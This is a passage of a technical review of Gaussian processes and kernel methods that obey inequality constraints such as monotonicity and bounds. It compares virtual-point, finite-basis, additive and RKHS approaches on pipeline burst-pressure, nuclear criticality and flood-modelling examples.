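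The difficult step is drawing samples of C. Drawing from the untruncated Gaussian and discarding the draws that break the limits is the obvious method, but it can reject almost all of them. In the pipe example, it keeps 77% of the draws with one virtual point at x = 1, 20% with the two end points and 6% with all three. In one of Agrell's experiments, with 80 virtual points, the share kept was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, which is too small for the method to be practical.

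The usual alternative, Gibbs sampling, updates one component of C at a time while holding the others fixed. It moves slowly when the components are strongly correlated, as slopes at neighbouring points are. Agrell used Zdravko Botev's newer method, minimax tilting, which shifts the proposed draws towards the permitted region and corrects for the shift. According to Agrell, Botev showed that it can produce exact samples in around 100 dimensions even when simple rejection would keep one draw in 10¹⁰⁰. The samples of C can be stored and reused for predictions at new inputs.

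A loop chooses the virtual points:

1. For each constraint, estimate the probability that it holds at each input, given the measurements and the virtual points so far.
2. Find the input and the constraint with the lowest probability.
3. Stop if that probability has reached a target. Otherwise, add a virtual point for that constraint at that input and start again.

Each constraint has its own points, so a constraint needs fewer of them when another constraint helps enforce it. In a one-dimensional test, Agrell fitted an increasing function between a lower bound of zero and a curved upper bound, with a target of 0.99. The loop placed 17 points for monotonicity and only 3 for the bounds. An increasing function that starts at or above zero stays there, so one point at the left-hand end was enough for the lower bound.

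Finding the lowest probability is difficult with several inputs, so the loop can search a random set of candidates instead of the whole range. Computing time grows with the cube of the total number of measurements and virtual points, and sampling C becomes the slowest step as virtual points are added.

Earlier researchers had used virtual points in other ways. Riihimäki and Vehtari (2010), in *Gaussian processes with monotonicity information*, gave each virtual slope a soft preference for the right sign and approximated the resulting posterior by a Gaussian. Da Veiga and Marrel (2012), in *Gaussian process modeling with inequality constraints*, covered any linear constraint and worked from the mean and covariance of the truncated Gaussian. Wang and Berger (2016) came closest to Agrell's method, using Gibbs sampling and a similar search for points. Golchi, Bingham and colleagues (2013), in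 *Monotone Emulation of Computer Experiments*, kept Riihimäki and Vehtari's soft preference but sampled the posterior instead of approximating it, and included the uncertainty about the kernel's settings. They weighted a slope s by Φ(τs), where τ sets the strictness and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. For a function that should increase, a slope of −0.1 has a weight of 16% at τ = 10 and practically none at τ = 100. Agrell notes that Golchi and colleagues' method has no strategy for choosing the points, which becomes a problem with more than a few inputs.

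### The pipeline study

Agrell used an equation in place of burst tests. It is a simplified formula from a DNV GL recommended practice for corroded pipelines, and it gives the capacity, the greatest pressure difference that a pipe with one rectangular defect can withstand:

P = 1.05 × 2tσᵤ/(D − t) × (1 − d/t)/(1 − (d/t)/Q), where Q = √(1 + 0.31 l²/(Dt))

Here σᵤ is the tensile strength of the steel (450 to 550 megapascals, MPa), t is the wall thickness (5 to 30 mm), and D is the outer diameter (10 to 50 times t). The defect has depth d, from zero to the full wall thickness, and length l, up to 1,000 mm. A pipe with every value at the middle of its range has a capacity of 21.6 MPa. Without the defect, its capacity would be 36.2 MPa. To imitate real tests, Agrell added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 MPa.

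Agrell gave the model noisy results from the equation and the signs of five partial derivatives, but not the equation itself. Capacity rises with steel strength and wall thickness, and falls with diameter, defect depth and defect length. Agrell took these signs from physical knowledge rather than from differentiating the formula, so they would still apply if the data came from full-scale tests.

The sign for wall thickness needs care because the model's inputs are σᵤ, D/t, t, d/t and l. Raising t while D/t and d/t stay fixed also makes the pipe wider and the defect deeper, which both weaken the pipe. Capacity still rises if it depends only on the steel and the pipe's proportions, as it does in the equation. In that case, enlarging every dimension by the same factor, including the defect's length, would leave capacity unchanged. Returning the defect to its original length would then increase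 capacity.

Each experiment fitted a GP to five or ten tests per input, spread evenly over the ranges. The loop then added virtual points until every constraint held with a probability of at least 0.7 at each of 2,500 random candidates. Agrell repeated each experiment 100 times and also ran versions with three or four inputs, with the remaining inputs fixed at their middle values. The table gives averages for the versions that used every available sign, with the figure for the same GP without constraints in brackets.

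| Inputs | Tests | Virtual points | Accuracy, Q² | Variance error, PVA | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 5.8 | 0.95 (0.95) | 1.47 (1.23) | 3.7 (6.1) |
| 3 | 30 | 3.9 | 0.97 (0.97) | 0.79 (0.79) | 3.1 (5.0) |
| 4 | 20 | 13.6 | 0.91 (0.91) | 1.56 (1.31) | 5.5 (9.6) |
| 4 | 40 | 12.8 | 0.97 (0.97) | 0.50 (0.48) | 4.0 (6.7) |
| 5 | 25 | 15.5 | 0.82 (0.81) | 1.12 (1.10) | 8.4 (14.4) |
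| 5 | 50 | 20.2 | 0.90 (0.90) | 0.67 (0.77) | 6.5 (11.3) |

Q² compares the squared errors of the predictions with those of a model that always predicts the average. A perfect model scores 1, and the model that predicts the average scores 0. The constraints hardly changed this score. In one version not shown in the table, with four inputs, 20 tests and three of the four signs imposed, it fell from 0.92 to 0.87.

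The intervals, however, became much narrower everywhere. With five inputs and 50 tests, the average width fell from 11.3 to 6.5 MPa. Engineers often use a low percentile of the predicted capacity as a cautious estimate, so the width affects the pressure they would allow in a pipeline. If the middle pipe's interval were of average width and centred on 21.6 MPa, its lower end would rise from about 16.0 to 18.4 MPa. Agrell argues that constraints avoid unnecessary caution, because the unconstrained model assigns probability to scenarios that physics rules out.

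The narrower interval is an improvement only if it still contains the true capacity as often as it should. Agrell checks this with the predictive variance adequation (PVA). Each test prediction's squared error is divided by its predicted variance, and the PVA is the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the average ratio. A PVA of 0 means that the predicted variances are right on average. A PVA of 0.67 means that the average ratio is off by a factor of about 2 in either direction, and 1.56 means a factor of nearly 5.

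By this measure the constraints did not reliably help. Across Agrell's twelve versions, PVA got worse in seven, stayed the same in one and improved in four. It mostly got worse with the smaller sets of tests, where constraints ought to be most valuable. PVA also doesn't distinguish a stated variance that is too low from one that is too high. A score of 0.67 could come from errors with twice the stated variance or half of it, and only the first would endanger a pipeline. Agrell did not report how often the pipeline intervals contained the true capacity, so the results do not show which occurred.

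### The robot arm

Constraints improved accuracy more in a second study. The model learned to predict the position, along one axis, of the tip of a two-segment robot arm from the segments' lengths and the two joint angles. The constraints specified whether lengthening each segment would raise or lower this position. Because that depends on the angles, the limits a and b varied with the input. Agrell used 40 exact observations and 80 virtual points, again with 100 repetitions.

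Q² rose from 0.76 to 0.88, and the average width of the 95% interval fell from 0.99 to 0.54. PVA improved only slightly, from 3.03 to 2.85. At 2.85, the ratio of squared error to stated variance was still off by a factor of about 17.

The difference between the unconstrained models helps to explain why accuracy improved for the robot arm but not for the pipeline. The chance that the unconstrained GP would satisfy the constraint at every virtual point was about one in 900 for the pipeline with five inputs and 50 tests, but only about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ for the robot arm. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the arm had four times as many virtual points. Still, Agrell reads the small number of points in the pipeline study as a sign that its GP already satisfied the constraints almost everywhere. Adding the constraints could then rule out unlikely curves without changing the average much.

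Agrell also used the robot arm to test Da Veiga and Marrel's shortcuts. Their quicker way of finding virtual points worked about as well as sampling. But also treating the final prediction as Gaussian widened the average interval from 0.54 to 0.83, which removed much of the benefit.

### What the target probability guarantees

Agrell writes that virtual points can make the constraint hold "globally with sufficiently high probability". The loop's stopping rule guarantees less than that phrase suggests, because the target applies to each input and each constraint separately.

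Suppose the target is 0.7 and we draw ten curves that should all be falling. If we divide the range into ten parts, each curve can rise in three of them, arranged so that three curves rise in each part. Seven of the ten curves then fall at every input, so the model meets its target, but no curve falls over the whole range. The guarantee is weaker still with five constraints. Each can fail in 30% of the sampled functions at a given input, and the failures can be spread out so that no function has all five signs right there, even though the model meets the 0.7 target for each constraint.

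The pipeline study did not fully meet even this target. After the loop finished, Agrell ran a global search for the input where a constraint was least likely to hold. With five inputs, 50 tests and all five constraints, the lowest probability averaged 0.61 over the 100 repetitions. It averaged below 0.7 in seven of the twelve versions. The cause was that the candidate set was too sparse, since 2,500 random points in five dimensions are about as dense as a grid with fewer than five values per input. Agrell suggests using more candidates or a global search inside the loop.

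A function that obeys all five constraints everywhere must obey the one most likely to fail, at the input where it is most likely to fail. So, on average, at most 61% of the functions sampled from the five-input model can have obeyed all five constraints everywhere. The true share may be far lower, and the study gives no lower bound for it.

The mean prediction is not guaranteed to follow the expected trend either. Suppose strength should fall with depth, and at some depth 70% of the sampled slopes are −1 and 30% are +10. The constraint meets its target there, but the mean slope is +2.3, so the model predicts on average that a deeper defect makes the pipe stronger. This cannot happen at a virtual point, apart from the tiny effect of the added noise.

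All these probabilities also assume that the GP describes the pipe well. Agrell chose the kernel's settings by fitting the data without the constraints, because including them makes the calculation much harder. In the one-dimensional test, with seven exact observations, fitting without the constraints gave a length-scale of 0.26 and a model that Agrell called very poor. Including them gave 0.17, closer to the value of 0.1 Agrell had picked by hand. A length-scale that is too long makes the function look smoother than it is, and can make violations between virtual points seem less likely than they are.

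The envelopes in the previous section therefore do not apply to this model, because they require every function to obey the rule at every input. Virtual points make the functions strongly tend to obey it, but a proof requires a construction that also enforces the constraint between the points.

### Faster sampling and wider conditions

Two recent papers speed up this kind of conditioning, and one extends it well beyond linear constraints. *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints* (Zhang, Everink and Jørgensen, 2025) keeps the virtual points and tests two replacements for the sampler. The first is the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard algorithm that uses the slope of the probability density to move efficiently. The second adds random noise to a least-squares problem and solves it subject to the constraint, so that each solution is an independent sample. In the paper's tests, both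 predicted about as well as methods based on Gibbs sampling and took much less time, especially the second.

The second option, a constrained least-squares solution, does not sample the same distribution as truncation. In the pipe example, truncation moved the mean slope at x = 1 from −0.28 to −0.43 by discarding the positive values. Constrained least squares moves each positive value to the nearest permitted one, which is zero, so 23% of the samples have a slope of exactly zero and the mean is −0.33. Both sets of samples satisfy the rule at the virtual point, but their credible intervals differ. Zhang and colleagues state that virtual points relax the global constraint, so the second option is faster but gives no stronger guarantee.

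*Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (Moss, Astfalck and colleagues, 2026) builds on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. Normally a neural network must learn the direction of each step, but for a GP that direction has an exact formula, so no training is needed. An extra term then steers the samples towards any condition the user chooses, provided a computer can score how well a candidate function satisfies it.

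This allows conditions that Agrell's notation cannot express. Moss and colleagues conditioned a GP on the nonlinear equation of a swinging pendulum. Their method took about 4 seconds and had errors similar to those of two earlier methods, whose published time was about 100 seconds on comparable hardware. They also conditioned on written descriptions. In one example, a language model scored possible share prices for a company that enters liquidation on day 30, and the sampled curves matched the description.

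Moss and colleagues also repeated Agrell's one-dimensional test on a grid of 64 points. Their samples closely matched those from one specialised method that projects unconstrained samples onto permitted functions, and were better than those from another such method. They say their approach avoids the computational overhead of virtual points, but they did not time Agrell's method in this comparison.

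The wider scope comes with a softer constraint, because the method needs conditions that vary smoothly. It replaces "never decreasing" with a steep penalty on any decrease from one grid point to the next. A steeper penalty comes closer to a hard constraint, but only up to a point. In a test with a known answer, Moss and colleagues conditioned on 40 exact observations and gradually reduced the permitted error. The distance between their samples and the true posterior fell from 0.27 at a permitted error of 10⁻² to 0.05 at 10⁻³ and stayed there down to 10⁻⁵. It rose to 0.67 at 10⁻⁶ because the algorithm's 1,000 steps were too coarse to follow such a sharp condition.

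The condition also applies only at the grid points, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee it when they extend a sample to other inputs. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of grid points. A grid with ten values for each of the pipeline study's five inputs would have 100,000 points, ten times as many as in Moss and colleagues' largest example. Agrell's loop, by contrast, stopped after about 20 virtual points.

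## Gaussian processes that obey an inequality at every input

A GP constrained only at virtual points can still violate the inequality between them. One way to prevent this is to use only functions simple enough that checking a few points shows whether the inequality holds everywhere. *Gaussian Process Emulators for Computer Experiments with Inequality Constraints* (Maatouk and Bay, 2016) shows how to do this and still get probabilities from a GP. (DNV's position paper cites the journal version, dated 2017.) The method replaces the GP with a finite sum of fixed functions, called basis functions, each multiplied by a random coefficient. With well-chosen basis functions, the sum satisfies the inequality at every input exactly when the coefficients satisfy a short list of conditions.

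### Joining the dots

Take a single input and choose m points along its range, called knots, t₁ < t₂ < … < tₘ, with one at each end. The hat function hⱼ equals 1 at the knot tⱼ, falls in a straight line to 0 at the knots on either side, and stays at 0 beyond them. The approximation is

f(x) = ξ₁h₁(x) + ξ₂h₂(x) + … + ξₘhₘ(x)

where ξⱼ is the value of the original GP at tⱼ. The coefficients are therefore jointly Gaussian, and their covariances k(tᵢ, tⱼ) come straight from the kernel. In effect, the method draws a curve from the GP, keeps its values at the knots and joins them with straight lines.

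Between two neighbouring knots, only two of the hats are above zero, and those two add up to 1. So for x between tⱼ and tⱼ₊₁,

f(x) = (1 − w)ξⱼ + wξⱼ₊₁, where w = (x − tⱼ)/(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)

A weighted average of two numbers lies between them, so if every coefficient is between a and b, then f(x) is too, at every x. The slope of f between tⱼ and tⱼ₊₁ is (ξⱼ₊₁ − ξⱼ)/(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ), so f never decreases if each coefficient is at least as large as the one before it. If the slopes never decrease from one segment to the next, f is convex. These conditions are also necessary, because f equals ξⱼ at tⱼ, so any violation by the coefficients is also a violation by f at the knots. With ten knots, requiring that f never decrease means imposing nine inequalities on the coefficients.

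The first pipe example needs only three knots, at x = 0, 1 and 2, where x is defect depth. Exact tests give a strength of 1 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 2, which fixes the first and last coefficients. The middle coefficient is the strength at x = 1, which has a mean of 0.855 and a standard deviation of 0.59 before any constraint. Since strength never rises with depth, this coefficient must lie between 0.6 and 1. Truncating its distribution to that range gives a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.11. No probability remains outside the range, whereas three virtual points left 40% there.

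In the example, using only three knots also excludes some curves that obey the rule. At x = 0.5 the model's value is halfway between 1 and the middle coefficient, so it lies between 0.8 and 1, while the rule allows anything from 0.6 to 1. If a pipe's strength has already fallen to 0.7 at x = 0.5, the model gives that value no probability and dangerously overestimates the strength. A fourth knot at 0.5 restores the full range there.

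### Smoother curves

Joined dots have kinks. For a function with a continuous slope, Maatouk and Bay apply the hats to the slope instead:

f(x) = f(0) + s₁φ₁(x) + … + sₘφₘ(x)

Here sⱼ is the GP's slope at tⱼ, and φⱼ(x) is the area under hⱼ from 0 to x. The derivative of φⱼ is hⱼ, so the slope of f is made of straight lines joining the values s₁ to sₘ at the points t₁ to tₘ. By the argument about bounds, f never decreases if and only if no sⱼ is negative.

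In the pipe example, the slopes at 0, 1 and 2 must all be zero or negative, and the two tests require s₁/2 + s₂ + s₃/2 = −0.4. The strength at x = 1 is 1 + s₁/2 + s₂/2, which can range from 0.6 to 1. At x = 0.5 it is 1 + 0.375s₁ + 0.125s₂, which can range from 0.7 to 1. Agrell's three virtual points constrain the same three slopes, but Maatouk and Bay also make the slope linear between neighbouring knots, so it cannot become positive there.

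Convex functions need one more integration. The coefficients are now the GP's second derivatives at the knots, each basis function is a hat integrated twice, and the formula starts with f(0) + f′(0)x. The function is convex exactly when none of these second derivatives is negative.

Measurements can fall between knots, because each gives a linear equation in the coefficients. In general, a model needs more coefficients than measurements to fit exact data. Maatouk and Bay tested the monotone version on log(20x + 1), measured at seven inputs with a wide gap between 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary GP samples rose and fell in the gap, while every constrained sample stayed between the measurements on either side, 2.20 and 2.94, as monotonicity requires.

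### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for every function the finite model can produce, at every input between the first and last knots. It also holds for the mean prediction, which is an average of those functions, but not for the original GP, which the finite model only approximates.

At any x, the approximation is an average of the GP's values at the two surrounding knots, so its error is at most the largest change in the GP's curve within any one gap between knots. If the curve is continuous, that change shrinks to zero as the knots get closer. Maatouk and Bay conclude that the approximation converges to the GP uniformly over all inputs, with probability 1.

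That result concerns the GP before any constraint. For hat functions and noisy measurements, extending it to the constrained GP takes one more step, provided the GP has a nonzero probability of obeying the constraint. If a curve obeys the constraint, so does any approximation made by joining its values at the knots with straight lines, and if the curve breaks the constraint, so do these approximations once the knots are close enough. In the limit, the constraint therefore removes the same curves from the finite model as from the GP.

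Other basis functions make this harder. Jensen (2026), in *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions*, uses sine waves, whose advantage is that changing the kernel changes only the variances of the coefficients. But a sum of sine waves can decrease anywhere, and you can't tell from the signs of its coefficients whether it does. Jensen therefore constrains one coefficient, which multiplies a function h that rises throughout the interval. If this coefficient is large enough, the total rises everywhere, whatever the shape of the rest of the curve, g. The coefficient must be at least the maximum of −g′(x)/h′(x) over the interval, so a lower bound on one Gaussian coefficient replaces a constraint at every input.

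Jensen proves that this constrained model converges to the constrained GP for positive, monotone and convex functions of one input. The sampler must search the whole interval for that maximum each time it evaluates a candidate. Jensen therefore presents the method as an alternative to bases like Maatouk and Bay's and doesn't claim it is generally faster.

### Samplers, and a uranium sphere

*Finite-dimensional Gaussian approximation with linear inequality constraints* (López-Lopera, Bachoc and colleagues, 2018) extended the hat-function model to any set of linear inequalities on the coefficients. Users can combine several constraints or apply different ones to different parts of the input range. In one example, the function must increase up to x = 0.4 and after that only has to stay within bounds.

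Predictions still require samples from a truncated Gaussian, as in Agrell's method, so the authors timed five samplers. The table gives the seconds each took to draw 10,000 samples of 30 coefficients.

| Sampler | Bounds | Monotone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection, centred on the most probable function | 99.1 | 190.6 | too slow to run |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 52.2 | 96.6 | too slow to run |
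| Gibbs | 3.5 | 3.0 | 40.3 |
| Minimax tilting | 0.44 | 0.77 | 41.2 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.44 | 0.33 | 12.9 |

The first two samplers reject any proposal that breaks a limit, so they slow down as the number of limits grows. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves the sample like a particle that bounces off the limits, so it wastes few proposals. It was the fastest or tied for fastest in every column, and most later papers on this construction use it. *Efficient Bayesian shape-restricted function estimation with constrained Gaussian process priors* (Ray, Pati and Bhattacharya, 2019) instead gains speed by replacing the sharp limits with a smooth approximation, which makes the constraint soft.

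López-Lopera and colleagues then studied a nuclear safety problem. The effective neutron multiplication factor is the number of neutrons that a chain reaction produces divided by the number it loses. The reaction grows when this factor is above 1. The French nuclear safety institute IRSN supplied data for Lady Godiva, a spherical uranium device once at Los Alamos. The data give the factor at each combination of 11 radii and 11 densities of the sphere, 121 values in all. The factor is positive and rises with both radius and density.

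Trained on only four of the 121 values, an ordinary GP had a Q² of 0.08, barely better than predicting the average everywhere. A GP that obeyed both rules, with its kernel fitted the same way, had a Q² of 0.98. With eight values, the ordinary GP reached 0.998 and the constrained one 0.999. In further tests with twenty random designs for each of several sample sizes, the constrained models were often more accurate. Even where accuracy was similar, their predicted variances were more reliable by the PVA measure.

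For safety, the monotone guarantee may matter more than the score. If the model reproduces a measured value below 1 for one sphere, then no function in the model gives a value above 1 for a smaller and less dense sphere, regardless of the kernel or how few data there are.

### Fitting the kernel under a constraint

The kernel's parameters still affect everything inside the envelope. The ordinary fit, which Agrell used, maximizes the probability of the data, p(y), and ignores the rule. The constrained fit maximizes the probability of the data given that the function obeys the rule, which means maximizing

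log p(y) + log P(rule | y) − log P(rule)

The second term favours parameters under which the data make the rule likely. The third removes the advantage of parameters under which the rule was already likely before seeing the data. Neither term has a simple formula, so both need numerical approximation.

Bachoc, Lagnoux and López-Lopera (2018), in *Maximum likelihood estimation for Gaussian processes under inequality constraints*, proved that the choice between the two estimates stops mattering as the measurements fill a fixed region more and more densely. Both estimates then approach the same bell curve that the ordinary estimate approaches when there is no constraint. For example, if only the GP's variance is unknown, both have a standard error of √(2/n) times the true value, which is 10% for n = 200. Dense data already show whether the function rises, so the constraint adds almost no information.

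The proof covers bounds, monotonicity and convexity, and assumes the kernel family is correct. For Matérn kernels with up to three inputs, it applies to a combination of the variance and the length-scale, because even unlimited data from a fixed region cannot determine the two separately.

A pipeline operator has few measurements, so results about large samples are not much help. In simulations with small samples, Bachoc and colleagues found the constrained estimate generally more accurate, which fits Agrell's experience in one dimension. But in the uranium sphere example, with four measurements, constrained fitting lowered Q² from 0.98 to 0.91. López-Lopera and colleagues suspect that errors in approximating the extra terms reduce the benefit, and they consider ordinary fitting a good compromise, as long as the predictions themselves obey the constraint.

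### The price of more inputs

With several inputs, each basis function is a product of hat functions, one for each input, and the knots form a grid. Inside each cell of the grid, the function is a weighted average of its values at the corners, so the arguments about bounds and monotonicity still hold, provided the grid is complete. With ten knots for each of five inputs, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 coefficients. Their covariance matrix has 10 billion entries, which would take up 80 gigabytes in double precision.

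Bachoc, López Lopera and Roustant (2020), in *Sequential construction and dimension reduction of Gaussian processes under constraints*, put the practical limit for such grids at three to five inputs. Their algorithm, MaxMod, goes further by placing knots only where they make a difference. It starts with one input and two knots, so the first model is a straight line, and repeats three steps:

1. Try adding each unused input, with a knot at either end of its range, and try adding a knot to each input already in use, at the best position.
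2. For each option, compute the most probable function that fits the data and obeys the constraints. Measure how far it differs from the current one, as the average squared difference over all inputs, and divide by the number of coefficients the option adds.
3. Keep the option with the highest score.

The division matters because some options add many more coefficients than others. A model with three inputs and four knots each has 64 coefficients. A fifth knot for one input adds 16, while a fourth input adds 64. The algorithm also needs no new runs of the slow simulator, because it compares successive fits to the same data.

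Bachoc and colleagues proved that if MaxMod runs forever on a fixed set of data, it eventually uses every input and fills each input's range with knots. Its most probable function then converges to the best one available under the constraints, which is also the solution to constrained kernel interpolation. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in practice users stop the algorithm early, so some inputs may remain unused. An unused input has no effect on the prediction. The model still satisfies a "never decreasing" constraint on that input, but in a pipeline model this could mean that defect length made no difference to the prediction.

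In tests, MaxMod worked on functions with up to 20 inputs, only a few of which mattered. When many inputs matter and interact, the grid grows as fast as before.

### Adding up one curve per input

A much cheaper model assumes that the inputs do not interact:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each f has its own GP and its own knots, so the numbers of knots add instead of multiplying. Five inputs with ten knots each need 50 coefficients instead of 100,000. The sum of the fs is monotone in every input exactly when each f is monotone, which takes only nine inequalities per input.

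López-Lopera, Bachoc and Roustant (2022), in *High-dimensional Additive Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints*, compared the additive model with a full grid on a five-input function that is itself additive. The additive model had 100 coefficients, reached a Q² of 99.8%, and took 0.8 seconds to compute its mean prediction. The full grid was limited to 768 coefficients because more were impractical, and it reached a Q² of 98.5% after 24 minutes.

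They also applied an additive version of MaxMod to a flood study of the river Vienne by the French utility EDF. The study has 37 inputs, including the upstream flow and the shape and friction of the river bed. For 25 of them, experts knew whether increasing the input raises or lowers the water level. From 74 simulations, the algorithm mainly selected the same three inputs that an earlier analysis of all 20,000 simulations had found most important, and Q² passed 0.92 with those three. The earlier analysis had also found the additive assumption realistic for this river.

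An additive model is not realistic for the corroded pipeline, because in such a model lengthening a defect changes the burst pressure by the same amount at every depth. According to the burst-pressure formula, the mid-range pipe bursts at 21.6 MPa with a defect 500 mm long and half as deep as the wall, but at 36.2 MPa if either the length or the relative depth is zero. Lengthening the defect from 0 to 500 mm therefore lowers the burst pressure by 14.6 MPa at half depth and has no effect at zero depth.

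Across the four combinations of zero and middle values, the errors of any additive model must total at least 14.6 MPa, so at least one error is 3.6 MPa or more. The least-squares fit spreads the error evenly and predicts about 25.3 MPa for the long, deep defect, which is 3.6 MPa too high. That fit still gets the sign of both effects right everywhere, so the monotonicity guarantee would not reveal the mistake.

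Additivity also makes simple bounds harder to enforce, because one curve can be high where the others are low enough to keep the sum under its upper bound. In general, each of the 100,000 combinations of knots needs its own inequality. If the function also increases in every input, one inequality at the point where all inputs are at their maximum is enough.

### Blocks of interacting inputs

*Block-Additive Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints* (Deronzier, López-Lopera and colleagues, 2024) divides the inputs into blocks, uses a full grid within each block and adds up the results, so only inputs in the same block can interact. If two of five inputs interact and each input has ten knots, the model needs 130 coefficients, 100 for the interacting pair and 10 for each of the other three inputs. For the pipeline, a block containing defect depth and length could represent the interaction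 that the additive model misses.

The table shows how the two kinds of model scale. The tests used laptop processors, with three measurements per input for the block-additive model and two for the additive one. The "most probable function" is a single curve, which an optimizer can find without sampling.

| Model | Inputs | Coefficients | Most probable function | Mean of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
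| Additive | 100 | 500 | 0.4 s | 5.2 s (1,000 samples) |
| Additive | 250 | 1,250 | 4.2 s | 132 s (1,000 samples) |
| Additive | 1,000 | 5,000 | 262 s | 2.9 hours (50 samples) |
| Block-additive, pairs | 10 | 180 | 0.3 s | 15.7 s (10,000 samples) |
| Block-additive, pairs | 120 | 2,160 | 6.5 s | 47.7 s (100 samples) |

A full grid with six knots for each of 120 inputs would need about 10⁹³ coefficients, far more than these models use. But the test functions had exactly the structure that the models assumed. The additive runs also used kernel parameters set by hand, so their times don't include fitting them.

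The number of samples is a more serious limit for safety work. Fifty samples are enough to estimate a mean, but the lower end of a 95% interval would depend on the lowest one or two. At 1,000 inputs, it is computationally feasible to guarantee monotonicity, but not to draw enough samples for a reliable credible interval.

The 1,000-input run dates from 2022, and more recent work has pursued other goals. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still described constrained GPs as computationally challenging for high-dimensional problems. Jensen's October 2026 method constrains a function of one input. Jensen cites a 2025 paper by Maatouk and colleagues that handles larger problems by simulating the GP on correlated pieces of its domain.

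### Coastal flooding

Deronzier and colleagues tested the block-additive model on Les Boucholeurs, a district near La Rochelle on the French Atlantic coast that flooded during the storm Xynthia in February 2010. A hydrodynamic simulator had produced 200 values of the flooded area. The simulator's five inputs are the high-tide level, the peak of the storm surge, the time between the two, and how long the surge takes to rise and to fall. A higher tide or surge peak should never flood a smaller area, so the model had to be monotone in those two inputs and was unconstrained in the other three.

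The model predicts the logarithm of the area, so the predicted area is always positive without any inequality constraint. The monotone guarantee still holds because the logarithm is an increasing function.

A version of MaxMod that can also merge blocks selected the structure. It put tide, surge peak and timing in one block and gave the other two inputs a curve each, for a total of 28 coefficients. The ratio of squared error to total squared output was 0.0042. The earlier version of MaxMod, which had no additive structure, used 432 coefficients and had an error of 0.0088. Some of the improvement came from a new selection rule that also takes the error on the data into account.

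MaxMod has to find the blocks from the data, though, and may miss some when there are few data. Deronzier and colleagues repeated the exercise twenty times with 70 of the 200 simulations. MaxMod identified the interaction between tide and surge peak but had difficulty identifying the one between tide and timing, which an analysis of all 200 had also found to be relevant. In a synthetic test with six real inputs and twenty irrelevant ones, the algorithm found the correct blocks in all ten repetitions by the eleventh step. After the twelfth, it began to add irrelevant inputs. The monotone constraint held throughout because it holds for any choice of blocks, but the accuracy of the predictions depended on choosing the right blocks and stopping in time.

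## Kernel machines with guaranteed shape constraints

A finite-basis GP obeys an inequality at every input because it replaces the kernel's functions with simpler ones. Non-probabilistic kernel methods can give the same guarantee in the kernel's full function space, the RKHS, but they return a single function instead of a distribution. For kernel methods, DNV's position paper cites Yu's 2007 thesis, which predates these guarantees.

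### What Yu constrained

In *Incorporating Prior Domain Knowledge into Inductive Machine Learning*, Yu (2007) surveyed ways to give a learning algorithm facts that experts already know. Yu divided this knowledge into hard and soft, much like hard and soft constraints.

The part of the survey closest to DNV's proposal covers "hints", an idea from Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology. A monotonicity hint takes a pair of inputs x ≤ x′ and adds (f(x) − f(x′))² to the training error whenever f(x) > f(x′). If a model predicts a strength of 0.7 for one pipe wall and 0.6 for a thicker one, the penalty is 0.01. Training weighs this penalty against the fit to the data, so some violations can remain, and pairs outside the chosen set incur no penalty. Hints are therefore soft constraints at selected points, but they can still be useful. Yu reports that they improved a neural network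 for credit card data by nearly 2%.

Yu also proposed three methods and tested them on financial data. The first uses expert rules to label company announcements by their effect on share prices, and trains a classifier on the labels. The second helps a classifier find rare cases by replacing the common ones with averages of similar cases. Yu tested it on audit data with 13 rare cases and 1,271 common ones. An ordinary classifier found none of the rare cases in the test set, while Yu's found a quarter of them. The third selects input variables, and tunes itself until the variables that experts consider relevant correlate strongly enough with the output.

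These methods constrain the labels, the structure of the model and the measured correlations. None of them restricts the shape of the fitted function, so the thesis supports DNV's general idea but does not prove that a kernel model satisfies a rule at every input.

*Monotonic Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Learning* (Chuang, 2025) still uses constraints on pairs of inputs. It builds monotonicity into support vector regression, a standard kernel method, through inequalities between ordered inputs. Even if the model satisfies a finite list of these inequalities exactly, it can still violate monotonicity at inputs that are not on the list.

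### A safety margin at the centre of each ball

Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó (2020), in *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines*, guarantee that an inequality holds throughout the input range by imposing a stricter version of it at a finite set of points. They cover the range with small balls and require the function to satisfy the inequality at each centre by a margin larger than the most the function can change within a ball.

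The margin follows from two facts about an RKHS. The first is that the value of a function at x equals its inner product with the kernel bump centred there, f(x) = ⟨f, k(x,·)⟩. An inner product generalizes the dot product of two vectors, and the RKHS norm ‖f‖ plays the part of a vector's length. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. For a ball with centre c and any point x inside it,

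|f(x) − f(c)| = |⟨f, k(x,·) − k(c,·)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ × ‖k(x,·) − k(c,·)‖

The last factor depends only on the kernel, and its square is k(x, x) − 2k(x, c) + k(c, c). Let η be its largest value anywhere in the ball. Then f can fall by at most η‖f‖ between the centre and any other point, so f is non-negative throughout the ball if

f(c) ≥ η‖f‖

For the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, a ball of radius r has η² = 2 − 2exp(−r²/2). A radius of 0.1 gives η² = 0.00998 and η = 0.0999. A function of norm 2 must therefore be at least 2 × 0.0999 ≈ 0.2 at every centre to be provably non-negative over the whole range.

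The same argument works for constraints on slope and curvature, with derivatives of the kernel in place of the kernel. At a radius of 0.1, the margin is 0.10 times the norm for a bound on the function, 0.17 times for monotonicity and 0.39 times for convexity, so curvature constraints need smaller balls to keep the margin the same.

To fit an increasing function of one input to N measurements, with M balls, Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó solve

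minimize (1/N) Σ (yₙ − f(xₙ))² + λ‖f‖², subject to f′(cₘ) ≥ η‖f‖ at every centre cₘ

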